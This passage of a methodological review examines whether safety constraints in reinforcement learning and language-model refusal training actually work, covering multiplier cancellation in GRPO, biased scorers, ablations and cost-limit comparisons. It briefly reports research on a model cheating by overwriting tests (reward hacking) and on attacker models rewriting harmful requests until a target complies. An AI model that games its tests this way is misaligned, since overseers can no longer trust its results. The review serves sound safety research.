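| HalfCheetah, 20 | 2,596 / 106 | 2,104 / 3 | 2,794 / 0 | 2,048 / 1 |
| Walker2d, 20 | 2,698 / 10 | 2,652 / 2 | 2,635 / 1 | 2,686 / 3 |
| CarGoal1, 25 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 8.5 / 8.4 | 28.1 / 52.1 | 7.5 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 17.5 / 36.9 | 7.5 / 8.8 | 22.7 / 47.0 | 5.2 / 5.4 |

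On HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs under a speed limit, either selecting the data or replacing plain cloning with CDT was enough to keep the cost within the limit. An ablation that started with both changes and removed one at a time would therefore have made each look useless. On PointGoal1, a version of the Goal task, only selection brought the cost within the limit, and it reduced CDT's return by more than three quarters. CDT trained on all the data was less safe than plain cloning. Setting a lower target cost for CDT hardly helped on the Goal tasks. On CarGoal1, cutting the target to a fifth of the limit lowered the actual cost only from 40.9 to 37.8.

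CDT also differs from cloning in its network and in aiming for a high return, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to a constraint alone. The aim for a high return probably explains why CDT did badly when the data included unsafe episodes. Haroon and Fleming allowed more of these episodes into the selection and compared learners on the same PointGoal1 dataset, 32% of which was unsafe. Cloning had a cost of 16.1 and CDT 45.7. Their explanation is that cloning averages over the data, which is mostly safe, while CDT favors the episodes with the highest returns, which tend to be unsafe.

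Selection can also hurt by leaving too little data. CPL, which learns a policy directly from comparisons of clips, had a cost of 17 on Walker2d when trained on all the data and 51 when trained on the selected fifth. Training CPL on a random fifth would show how much of that increase is due to the smaller dataset.

Newer methods mix the two approaches further. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten safe episodes, ten high-scoring ones and the rest of the dataset, without any reward or cost labels. It met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of DSRL. Its safety depends on both the data and a constraint, because someone still had to choose the safe episodes and the learning rule keeps the policy close to behaviour those episodes support. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could drop the constraint while keeping all the episodes, or keep the constraint and replace the ten safe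 episodes with ten random ones.

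## How can an experimenter check that the constraint did anything?

Comparing training with and without a safety mechanism is informative only if the mechanism was working. A multiplier can rise throughout training without changing any policy update, and a limit can be so loose that the policy never exceeds it. Any gain in such a run must have come from something else. An experimenter can check for these problems with training logs and a few extra runs, as a recent study of language models shows.

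### Grading responses against each other

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect, but GRPO does without one. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a scorer gives each response a reward r, and the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / std(r),

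where r̄ and std(r) are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as comparing several answers to a single question.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, to refuse harmful requests, including those hidden in an image, without refusing harmless ones. A second model scored each response by the probability that it gave real help with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Han set a limit of 0.10, called a budget, on the average of each score. Each budget had its own multiplier, which followed the usual update and was capped at 10.

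Training lasted 80 steps, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt. A judge model that never supplied rewards then labelled the trained model's responses to 1,037 new adversarial prompts. The harm figures below are the percentages of these responses that the judge labelled harmful.

### How the multiplier cancels

On a harmful prompt, the reward before any penalty is 1 − p, where p is the harm score. Subtracting the penalty λp gives

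r_i = 1 − (1 + λ)p_i.

The group's mean is then 1 − (1 + λ)p̄ and its standard deviation is (1 + λ) std(p), so

A_i = −(1 + λ)(p_i − p̄) / [(1 + λ) std(p)] = −(p_i − p̄) / std(p).

The multiplier λ cancels out of the advantages. Suppose four responses have harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. With λ at 0, their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. With λ at 4, they are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. The advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63 in both cases, so the model learns the same thing.

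In Han's experiment, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, while the estimated harm rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.21. After training, harm was 10.2% with the budgets and 8.9% without them, averaged over three seeds each, and no seed had less harm with the budgets. An experimenter who checked only the multiplier would have thought that safety had a large weight in training.

The algebra doesn't quite describe this run, because the penalty used a corrected version of the harm score (explained below) while the rest of the reward used the raw score. A large λ could therefore change the spacing between responses in a group, but not how much the group as a whole counted. Han doesn't report a run of standard GRPO that used raw scores in both the penalty and the rest of the reward, where the cancellation would be exact.

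Two changes let the multiplier through. One leaves out the division, so the advantage on a harmful prompt is −(1 + λ)(p_i − p̄). The other, from an earlier method called Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and the cost separately and applies the multiplier afterwards. Han compared these with standard GRPO and with dividing by the spread of the whole batch:

| Advantage | No budget | Budgets, raw scores | Budgets, corrected scores | Seeds |
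|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by group spread (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | not run | 10.2% | 3 |
| Divided by batch spread | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Not divided | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 3 |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 3 |

The first and last rows have the same baseline because the two methods are identical without a budget. Dividing by the batch spread keeps the multiplier in the formula, but a higher multiplier also increases the spread, which mostly weakens the updates from harmless prompts. The differences in that row are small enough to be due to chance.

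### Where a multiplier can end up

Even a multiplier that reaches the updates may not enforce the intended limit. It responds to the scorer's average, which may differ from the true rate. If the scorer's average is too high by b, the multiplier settles when the true rate is ε − b, where ε is the budget. Han shows that if the multiplier settles at all, it must be in one of three states:

- **Interior:** it lies between zero and its cap, and the true rate is ε − b.
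- **Inactive:** it is zero, and the true rate is at or below ε − b.
- **Saturated:** it is at its cap, and the true rate is at or above ε − b. The cap now determines the outcome, and small changes to the budget have no effect.

Han's main scorer, an open model with 4 billion parameters, overstated the refusal rate by 0.16. The refusal budget was 0.10, so the refusal multiplier could settle below its cap only if the true refusal rate were −0.06, which is impossible. The multiplier kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and the growing penalty on refusals made the harm budget harder to meet.

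To correct this, Han fitted a map from raw scores to the rates in labelled training responses. With about 200 labels per question, both biases fell to about 0.01. Harm fell from 12.7% to 8.1% when only the refusal score was corrected, to 8.7% when only the harm score was corrected, and to 7.1% when both were. These figures come from one seed, with undivided advantages. The separate reductions of 4.6 and 4.0 points sum to 8.6, but correcting both scores reduced harm by only 5.6 points, so the two effects overlap by 3 points.

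In a further experiment, Han used a different scorer, Jev, which is designed to return accurate probabilities. Han deliberately distorted its scores by replacing each score p with p^0.3 or p³ in the penalty and the multiplier update. Neither change affects which response ranks as more harmful, but p^0.3 raises a score of 0.1 to 0.50, and p³ lowers it to 0.001.

With scores inflated to p^0.3, both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10 in all three seeds. With scores deflated to p³, the harm multiplier rose briefly and then returned to zero in all three. Average harm was 7.1% with the inflated scores, 7.5% with unmodified scores, 12.2% with the deflated scores and 11.0% without a budget. The saturated runs therefore had about as little harm as the properly controlled ones, and an experimenter could tell only from the multiplier logs that the budget had stopped mattering.

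The distortions also change the spacing between scores, which affects the penalty on each response when the advantages aren't divided. The three states are good evidence for Han's analysis, but the 7.1% reflects both the high multiplier and the altered spacing. Distorting only the scores in the multiplier update would separate the two effects.

### Changing the budget

If a constraint works, a tighter limit should produce less harm, just as a larger dose of a working drug should have more effect. Han ran this dose test with Jev and undivided advantages, and also trained with fixed weights. Each row is a single seed:

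| Setting | Harm multiplier at the end | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0 | 12.2% |
| Budget 0.20 | 0.00 | 12.0% |
| Budget 0.10 | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Budget 0.05 | 3.78 | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 1.42 | 12.0% |

With the loosest budget, the multiplier peaked at 0.98 and was back at zero by step 53. The trained model was about as harmful as one trained without a budget: compared with that model, it lost 29 harmful responses and gained 27. Adding the budget code therefore had no visible effect of its own, which makes it less likely that another, unnoticed change came in with the budget.

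The difference between the two tighter budgets is much less certain. Han repeated the 0.10 budget with two more seeds, and harm ranged from 5.1% to 9.8%, far wider than the gap between 7.6% and 6.5%. The order was the same on all four sets of test prompts, but the same trained models answered all four, so new training runs might give a different one. The tightest budget also hadn't taken full effect, since the estimated harm rate was still 0.09 after 80 steps and the multiplier was still rising.

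### Holding the weight fixed

The fixed-weight runs test whether the multiplier has to adapt. A fixed weight of 2, the highest value the multiplier reached under the 0.10 budget, gave 8.1% harm, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.6% with the budget. So in this seed the penalty explains the gain, and adapting its weight added little or nothing beyond finding a suitable value.

A weight of 1.42, the multiplier's final value, gave 12.0%. Han concludes that an experimenter can find out which weight works only from the multiplier's path during training. One seed is too little evidence for this. Harm fell by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 points in the three seeds with a budget of 0.10, so an unlucky seed could explain why a weight of 1.42 appeared useless.

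An experimenter can also compare the fixed-weight run with a control that changes only the sampling. When the advantages aren't divided, a weight of 2 triples the advantage of every response to a harmful prompt. Drawing each harmful prompt three times as often as each harmless one would have the same average effect on the harmful prompts' share of the update. If the trainer originally draws evenly from Han's 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, this change would raise the harmful prompts' share of the draws from 37.5% to 64%. A run with that mix and no budget would show how much of the constraint's benefit a change in sampling could reproduce.

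### Which baseline?

Harm was 8.9% with standard GRPO. Leaving out the division of advantages raised it by 4.2 points, to 13.1%, and the budgets, with corrected scores, then lowered it by 7.0 points, to 6.1%. Comparing only the full method with standard GRPO would show a reduction of 2.8 points, less than half of the budgets' effect.

The 7.0 points correctly measure what the budgets did for this version, but the 2.8 points are more useful for deciding whether to replace standard GRPO. Standardising reward and cost separately would be the better replacement because it reached 4.8%, even though its budgets lowered harm by only about 4 points.

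Part of the 7-point effect could come from larger updates. Without the division, a group whose scores barely differ hardly changes the model, and a multiplier of 2.5 makes updates from harmful prompts 3.5 times as large. But update size can't explain the whole effect, because with raw scores the harm multiplier ended even higher, at 2.96 on average, and harm fell only from 13.1% to 11.9%. The refusal multiplier had risen to 2.90 and was pushing the model in the opposite direction, so the balance between the two penalties also matters.

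Along with these gains, standardising separately with corrected scores slightly raised refusals on 100 harmless test prompts, from 1.3% to 4.0% averaged over three seeds. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of those harmless prompts.

### The same selected prompts in every run

Han started with 598 harmful prompts and sampled four responses to each from the untrained model. Han kept the 130 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless responses, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all score the same. Training used 120 of these prompts.

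Every run used the same prompts, so this selection can't explain the differences between runs, but it limits how far the results apply to other training sets. On the original 598 prompts, most groups would initially have had uniform outcomes, so even a working multiplier would have had little effect. The budget of 0.10 also refers to the harm rate on these selected prompts, which may be very different from the rate among real users.

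The benefit extended to new test prompts. On HADES, a set of attacks with specially altered images, harm fell from 28.9% under standard GRPO to 12.8% with separate standardisation and corrected scores, and it fell in all three seeds. But nobody has shown how large the budgets' effect would be after training on unselected prompts.

### When only part of the multiplier cancels

The multiplier cancels completely in Han's formula because the reward and the penalty on a harmful prompt both depend only on p. Usually the reward measures something else, such as progress towards a goal. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced Constrained GRPO, worked out what happens then. If the combined reward is S = λ_R R − λ_C C, standard GRPO gives the standardised cost an effective weight of

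λ_C × std(C) / std(S),

and the same formula applies to the reward R. The weights therefore depend on how much reward and cost happen to vary within each group.

Suppose the multiplier is near its maximum, with a weight of 0.98 on cost and 0.02 on reward. If every response in a group has the same cost, then std(S) is 0.02 × std(R), and the effective weight on reward is 1. Training on that group therefore optimizes reward at full strength, however small the chosen weight is.

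This may explain a result from a driving benchmark, where Girgis and colleagues trained a model to plan a car's path. One constraint required the car to stay on the drivable area in 99% of cases. Under standard GRPO, the constraint's multiplier rose almost to the maximum, but the policy never met the target in training and kept making faster progress along the route. Standardising separately made the policy respond to the multiplier. In the main tests, which used new scenes, 92.8% of plans from this version stayed on the drivable area, compared with 88.7% from the standard version, so both fell short of the target. The paper gives one score per method and no measure of variation between seeds.

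The distortion can also make a constraint too strong. Girgis and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid containing lava and set a limit of 0.01 on the rate of stepping into it. Over five seeds, standard GRPO drove that rate almost to zero while the multiplier stayed small. They also tried nine fixed weights, from 0 to 1. With standard GRPO, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, almost eliminated visits to lava, so larger weights could do little more. With separate standardisation, the lava rate fell gradually as the weight increased. A dose test can therefore detect a constraint that works but can't be adjusted. *SafeDojo*, the robot arm method discussed earlier, has since adopted separate standardisation.

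### The same checks for control tasks

For a robot or a heating system, the easiest check is also to record the multiplier. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to keep a house at comfortable temperatures using as little energy as possible. They set the cost limit at zero. Because the cost can't be negative and some episodes start outside the comfortable range, the multiplier could only rise. It reached its cap of 100 in all ten runs (two algorithms, five seeds each).

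The constrained controllers used about 30% more energy than the same algorithms with a fixed weight of 2. Because this difference depends on the cap they chose, Liebeskind and colleagues also trained both algorithms with a fixed weight of 100. With that weight, DDPG's energy use was within 2.5% of the constrained version's, and the building spent less time outside the comfortable range. SAC used about 10% more energy than its constrained version but also kept the building more comfortable. Tuning may account for some of this, because they chose the constrained versions' settings for low energy use, as long as discomfort was no worse than under an ordinary controller, whereas they chose the fixed-weight versions' settings to minimise the weighted total.

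Changing the multiplier's cap can also reveal saturation. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested a method for choosing between quadrotor controllers, with an overshoot budget of 1.75 cm. With a cap of 0.1, the multiplier stayed at the cap and overshoot stayed near 2.0 cm. With caps of 5 or more, overshoot settled at the budget and the exact cap hardly mattered. In a language model experiment, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) got scores identical to four decimal places with caps of 5, 10 and 20, which suggests that the multiplier never reached even the lowest cap.

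A dose test needs limits on both sides of the point where the constraint starts to bind. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that lowering the cost limit from zero to a negative value made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian, whereas CPO's violations fell to zero or nearly zero and it lost much of its performance. When the cost is never negative, a limit of zero already keeps the multiplier from falling, and a negative limit only makes it rise faster, so this result doesn't show that PPO-Lagrangian's constraint was useless. Trying limits of 10, 25 and 50, plus one above the unconstrained agent's cost, would be a much more informative test.

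The experimenter should measure the actual cost as well as the quantity that the multiplier acts on. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier to make a trained agent avoid actions with a high predicted cost. The paper proves that, for a given history, raising the multiplier never increases the predicted cost of the next action. But different actions lead to different situations, so the cost of the whole episode could still rise. In tests with three seeds, average cost was lower with the multiplier in all five environments, and average return was lower in four.

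The intervention rate, recorded separately for training and testing, is the safety filter's equivalent of the multiplier log. In *Learning When to Act*, the trained SAC agents needed no interventions in tests on three simulated machines. The filter can't have improved those test scores by correcting mistakes, so any benefit must have come through training. If a filter intervenes on nearly every step, as one did in the docking study by Hamilton and colleagues, the score reflects the backup controller more than the agent.

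The experimenter can also vary a filter's settings, such as the angle at which the backup controller takes over from a balancing agent. One version should have an angle so large that the filter never intervenes. That version should perform like the unfiltered agent, apart from variation between seeds. If it doesn't, the two training programs differ in some other way, and the experimenter needs to find that difference before crediting the filter with any gain.

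## In language model safety training, how much comes from choosing what to learn from?

Han selected harmful prompts that the untrained model answered safely only some of the time, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all score the same. How often such groups occur depends on how often the model answers a prompt safely.

Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt safely with probability p, and a scorer marks each response as either safe or unsafe. A group of G independent responses then contains both kinds with probability

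P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each response is safe with probability p, the probability that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.1 and only 0.15 at p = 0.02. At p = 0.02, a trainer would need about 35 responses per prompt to get a mixed group half the time. But when a rare safe response does appear, it gets a large weight. If one response in eight is safe, its advantage is 2.65, and each unsafe response has an advantage of −0.38.

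The same safety reward can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on which prompts the trainer uses and how many responses the model writes to each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. When they trained models with ordinary GRPO on harmful prompts, every response was unsafe in half of the eight-response groups.

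When safety scores are graded, GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, so two responses scoring 0.10 and 0.12 get the same advantages as two scoring 0.10 and 0.90. The model therefore learns something even from a group of all-unsafe responses, but only to prefer the slightly less harmful ones.

### The four parts of Beacon

Chen and colleagues propose Beacon, a method that adds four parts to GRPO. They tested it on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

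| Part | What it does | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Response filtering | drops the two middle-ranked responses in each group of eight | sampling change |
| Safe references | trains the model to reproduce a stored safe response to each harmful prompt | both |
| Separate rewards | scores responses to harmful prompts on safety alone, and responses to harmless prompts on usefulness and honesty too | safety mechanism |
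| Benign KL penalty | penalises departures from the original model on harmless prompts | safety mechanism, if refusing harmless requests counts as a safety error |

The filter pairs the response that has the highest advantage with the one that has the lowest, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps in advantage. In the example with one safe response in eight, this drops two unsafe responses and raises the safe response's share of the total absolute advantage from 50% to 58%. The filter can't help a group that contains no safe response.

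The references can help such a group. They are a sampling change because they add text that the model didn't write during training. They are also a safety mechanism because each one has passed a safety classifier and the model learns to imitate it. A reference supplies both a situation and the right answer, whereas a robot given new states in its training data still has to work out what to do in them.

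Beacon's basic objective already includes a KL penalty with a weight of 1 on every prompt, so the extra KL penalty only about doubles that weight on harmless prompts.

### What does the ablation measure?

The main safety score is an error rate averaged over four tests. Three measure how often the model gives harmful responses, and the fourth measures how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). The ablation used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column below is the average harm rate on the first three tests, calculated from the other figures by assuming that the safety error includes over-refusal.

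| Version | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Implied harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.52% | 2.00% | not reported | 20.0% |
| Filtering only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 24.3% | 3.5% |
| Filtering and references | 2.36% | 14.40% | 49.7% | impossible |
| All but filtering | 5.42% | 1.40% | 50.5% | 6.8% |
| All but references | 4.68% | 1.60% | 50.4% | 5.7% |
| All but separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.80% | 50.3% | 0.1% |
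| All but benign KL | 2.25% | 6.60% | 50.3% | 0.8% |
| Full Beacon | 1.88% | 1.20% | 50.6% | 2.1% |

The full method's four test results average 1.88%, so the average in that row includes over-refusal. In the third row, over-refusal of 14.40% would by itself add 3.60 points to a four-test average, but the reported average is only 2.36%. Either that average leaves out over-refusal or one of the row's figures is wrong.

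If the safety error figures for the other partial versions also exclude over-refusal, they are harm rates, and removing the separate rewards or the KL penalty leaves harm close to the full method's 2.1%. If the figures include over-refusal, those two parts made the model more harmful. Under either reading, removing the filter raises harm to 5.4–6.8%, and removing the references raises it to 4.7–5.7%.

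Filtering out two middling responses from each group of eight seems to have cut plain GRPO's harm from 20% to about 5% or less. That apparent effect is surprisingly large for a filter that can't add a safe response to a group without one. Three other methods designed to restore GRPO's missing signal had safety errors between 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO.

Chen and colleagues don't say which reward the ablation used in place of the separate rewards, so the two runs may have differed in more than the filter. They also chose how many responses to keep by comparing safety and reasoning scores, and they report no variation between seeds. Dropping two random responses from each group would show whether the ranking matters.

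They credit the references with raising the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. But the version without references, which used the separate rewards and the KL penalty instead, also reached 50%. Adding references to the filter raised the share by 25 points, while removing them from the full method lowered it by only 0.3 points, so either the references or the other two parts were enough to reach about 50%. This share is also a poor guide to safety here, because six of the seven versions are within one point of each other while their safety errors range from 1.88% to 5.42%.

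### The missing half of the experiment

Four parts allow 16 combinations. If plain GRPO counts as the version with none of them, the published results cover eight. The missing versions are:

- references, separate rewards or the benign KL penalty alone
- every pair except filtering with references

The most useful missing run would combine separate rewards with the KL penalty and leave out the other two parts. Grouping the parts shows why. Each cell gives harm, then over-refusal, and the top right cell assumes that the 2.36% leaves out over-refusal:

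| | Ordinary data | Filtering and references |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 20.0% / 2.0% | 2.4% / 14.4% |
| Separate rewards and benign KL | no run | 2.1% / 1.2% |

Changing the data apparently produced nearly all the reduction in harm but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Adding the separate rewards and KL penalty then removed most of those extra refusals. Because the data changes came first, they get credit for any improvement that the other two changes could also have made alone. If the missing run, with the separate rewards and KL penalty but not the data changes, also had a harm rate of about 3%, those two would have achieved almost all the reduction by themselves.

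### What the references achieve alone

An earlier study, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), comes close to filling another missing cell. It used the dataset from which Beacon took its references, but without any reinforcement learning. *ThinkSafe* gave a frozen copy of the model each harmful prompt with an added instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. A safety classifier removed any unsafe responses. The model then trained to reproduce the remaining responses without seeing the instruction, along with its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts. This kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning.

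Supervised training on this data lowered Qwen3-8B's safety error from 19.57% to 4.50% on the four tests that Beacon used. Beacon lowered it to 1.88%, so the supervised training achieved about 85% of Beacon's improvement. However, removing the references from Beacon loses only 16% of that improvement. Both figures can be right, because Beacon's other parts produce much of the same improvement when the references are missing. The 85% also includes the effect of training on harmless prompts, which Beacon handles differently.

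Chen and colleagues' result for supervised fine-tuning combined with GRPO doesn't fit easily with this. Its error was 12.49%, much worse than ThinkSafe's 4.50%. If both used the same supervised data, adding GRPO undid about half of the benefit. But they don't describe the data for the combined run, so that data may have been less effective.

### Same prompts, different responses

Lee and colleagues also compared several ways of producing training responses to one collection of prompts. None of the versions below used a constraint or a safety reward, and all trained Qwen3-8B:

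| Training responses | Safety error |
|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% |
| Written by a much larger model | 29.4% |
| Written by the model itself, without the refusal instruction | 21.3% |
| A fixed opening line about thinking of safety | 11.5% |
| Written by the model itself, with the refusal instruction | 4.5% |

Changing only the responses moved the error by 25 points. Most of ThinkSafe's improvement came from the refusal instruction. The classifier can't have contributed much, since it removed only 0.16% of this model's responses to harmful prompts once the instruction was added.

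However, the version without the instruction is a weak test of filtering because it kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model answered safely half the time had a 3% chance of being included, compared with 77% for one it answered safely 95% of the time, so the model trained mostly on prompts it already handled well. Requiring only one safe response out of five would have raised the first prompt's chance to 97%.

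SafePath, the opening-line method, originally used 400 examples and had an error of 20.65%, about 16 points worse than ThinkSafe. With ThinkSafe's larger set of prompts, its error fell to 11.5%. The larger set therefore accounted for more than half of ThinkSafe's lead, and better responses accounted for the remaining 7 points.

### Selected responses or a safety reward?

Lee and colleagues also used a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compare their method with GRPO using a safety reward on the same prompts. GRPO lowered the safety error from 48.2% to 37.0%. Supervised training on the selected responses lowered it to 29.7% and took about a seventh of the time. GRPO did slightly better on reasoning tests, averaging 45.7% against 44.0%.

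The two methods differ in which model writes the responses (the one being trained or a frozen copy) and in what the model being trained learns from (a classifier's scores or the text itself). A third method, on-policy self-distillation, combines features of both. As in GRPO, the model being trained writes the responses, but it learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of a frozen copy that has the refusal instruction.

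This third method had an error of 28.9%. Replacing the reward with guidance from the frozen copy lowered the error by 8.1 points compared with GRPO, with the model still learning from its own responses. Using stored responses instead changed the error by less than a point. The advantage over GRPO therefore seems to come almost entirely from the guidance, not from the source of the responses. These are single results with no measure of variation, and nobody tested the fourth combination, stored responses with a safety reward.

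A trainer can also use a detector of bad responses for either approach, by dropping the responses it flags or by penalising them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two on coding tasks where a small model could cheat by overwriting the tests. They recommend dropping flagged responses when the detector reads the model's internal activations, but found no benefit from dropping them when the detector was another language model.

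### Reinforcement learning, then selected refusals

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in two stages to refuse disguised harmful requests. An attacking model rewrote harmful requests until the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complied. The target was then trained with GRPO on about 800 of these rewrites and about 800 of the original requests, which it already refused. Complying earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1, depending on the quality of the refusal.

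GRPO raised the refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. The mixed-group formula predicts no learning signal at exactly 0%, so the model must have occasionally refused rewrites during training or learned from the original requests. Even a 2% refusal rate would be enough to start learning, because with six responses per prompt, 11% of groups would be mixed, or about 180 groups over the two passes through the rewrites.

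The original requests probably affected training, although mainly by teaching the model to write better refusals. The model refused nearly every time, but the refusals differed in quality, and dividing by the spread of the rewards turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue instead that these requests gave almost no signal because the model nearly always refused.

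The second stage was rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO-trained model wrote several responses to each rewrite, and the trainer kept the best refusal. If the model refused a given rewrite 48% of the time, eight attempts would almost certainly include a refusal, but if it refused 2% of the time, the chance would be only 15%. When no refusal appeared, another model wrote one. The training set also included refusals of the original requests and helpful answers to harmless prompts.

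Together, the two stages lowered a score for useful harmful content from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43%, averaged over five attack methods and two sets of prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report this score for either stage alone. The 48% refusal rate shows that GRPO had some effect, but it was measured on rewrites the model trained on, and there is no matching figure after the second stage. Running the supervised stage without GRPO, with another model writing any missing refusals, would show whether the reinforcement learning was necessary.

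### Changing only the attacks

CHASE does include a good test of the training prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated both stages with the same settings but replaced the rewrites with prompts from PAIR, an existing automated attack. The average score fell by 28.6% with the PAIR prompts, compared with 43.2% with the rewrites.

That average greatly understates the difference between the two models, because PAIR is also one of the five test attacks. On PAIR, the model trained on PAIR prompts reduced the score by 79%, compared with 24% for the model trained on the rewrites. On the other four attacks, the reductions were 9% and 51%, respectively. The reward and both training stages were the same, so the choice of prompts determined which attacks each model learned to resist.

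The choice of harmless prompts probably mattered too. They came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the trained model refused none of 100 Alpaca prompts held back for testing. But it complied with only 44% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. It did worst on requests about games and fiction, complying with 8% of those in one category. The attacker's rewrites often used fictional settings, so the training data contained many fictional requests to refuse and perhaps very few to answer. Adding harmless requests about fiction to the supervised data, with the reward unchanged, would test whether this imbalance caused the refusals.

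## At what cost level, and over how many runs, should methods be compared?

A method that raises both return and cost may only be taking more risk. On the easiest level of the pushing task in *CRAX*, with a cost limit of 25, Tomilin and colleagues found that P3O got a return of 47.7 at a cost of 26.7, while PPO-Lagrangian got 26.6 at a cost of 17.6. PPO-Lagrangian left about 30% of the cost limit unused, and these figures don't show how much of the 21-point gap in return it could have closed by using the rest.

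*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks methods by the cost limit before return, as does the ranking that Ray and colleagues proposed. This order can make tiny differences in cost decisive. On the easiest Goal task in *CRAX*, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Only costs below 25 counted as safe, so PPO-Lagrangian won the task. New seeds could easily reverse a cost difference of 0.2.

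### Tracing return against cost

A better comparison trains each method under several limits and plots its return against the cost it actually reached. Here is an invented example:

| Limit | Method A: cost | Method A: return | Method B: cost | Method B: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 35 | 35 | 24 | 25 | 23 |

Method B earns more than method A when they are compared at the same actual cost, although A earns 2 points more when both have a cost limit of 25. B stays well below its limit, and its actual cost is 25 when its limit is 35. At that cost, B earns 23 and A earns 20. At a cost of 16, B earns 18, while a straight line between A's first two results gives an estimate of 12.8 for A.

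B still has a flaw, because somebody who sets its limit to 25 and changes nothing else will get a return of 18. An engineer who can adjust the limit should prefer B, but she should choose the setting on one group of seeds and report results from another. Otherwise, she may pick a setting whose cost was low by luck.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so unequal costs distort a comparison most when the limit is tight. *SHAPO* (2026), which changes how existing safe methods update their policies, varied the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier instead and found a better trade-off between return and cost in every setting.

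*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compares methods by how often they reach the Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method does at least as well on both reward and violations and better on one. This is a weak test by itself, since an agent that does nothing and never violates a constraint can be on the frontier.

An unconstrained agent has no cost limit to vary, which is a problem for the four-cell comparison of mechanism and sampling. The experimenter can attribute changes in return and changes in cost separately, or replace the "no mechanism" condition with a fixed penalty tuned to the same cost. The second option measures what the mechanism adds beyond a simple penalty.

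However, a fixed penalty may not reach the required cost. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tried four penalty weights in *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom. In a task where the agent climbs down a cave, a weight of 0.5 gave a return of 442 at a cost of 399, and a weight of 1 gave a return of 197 at a cost of 2.3. More weights might fill the gap, but the agent may have few options between leaping down and taking the stairs.

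### Choosing a limit that separates the methods

If the cost limit is too tight, every method fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to six tasks. On two of them, the returns of all four methods fell to near zero, so the results on those two tasks couldn't show which method was best.

A limit can also be so loose that a method can meet it without a safety mechanism. On the easiest level of a walking task in *CRAX*, unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit with a return of 8,262, while FOCOPS had a return of 877. Since the limit allowed PPO's much higher return, the need to meet it can't explain FOCOPS's low one.

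PPO also met the cost limit on another easy task, where a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, and it earned 5,230 against 2,793 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, and its average cost never exceeded the limit. If the multiplier had stayed at zero, the two methods should have trained alike. Either the multiplier rose briefly in some runs, or the gap comes from chance or some other difference between the programs.

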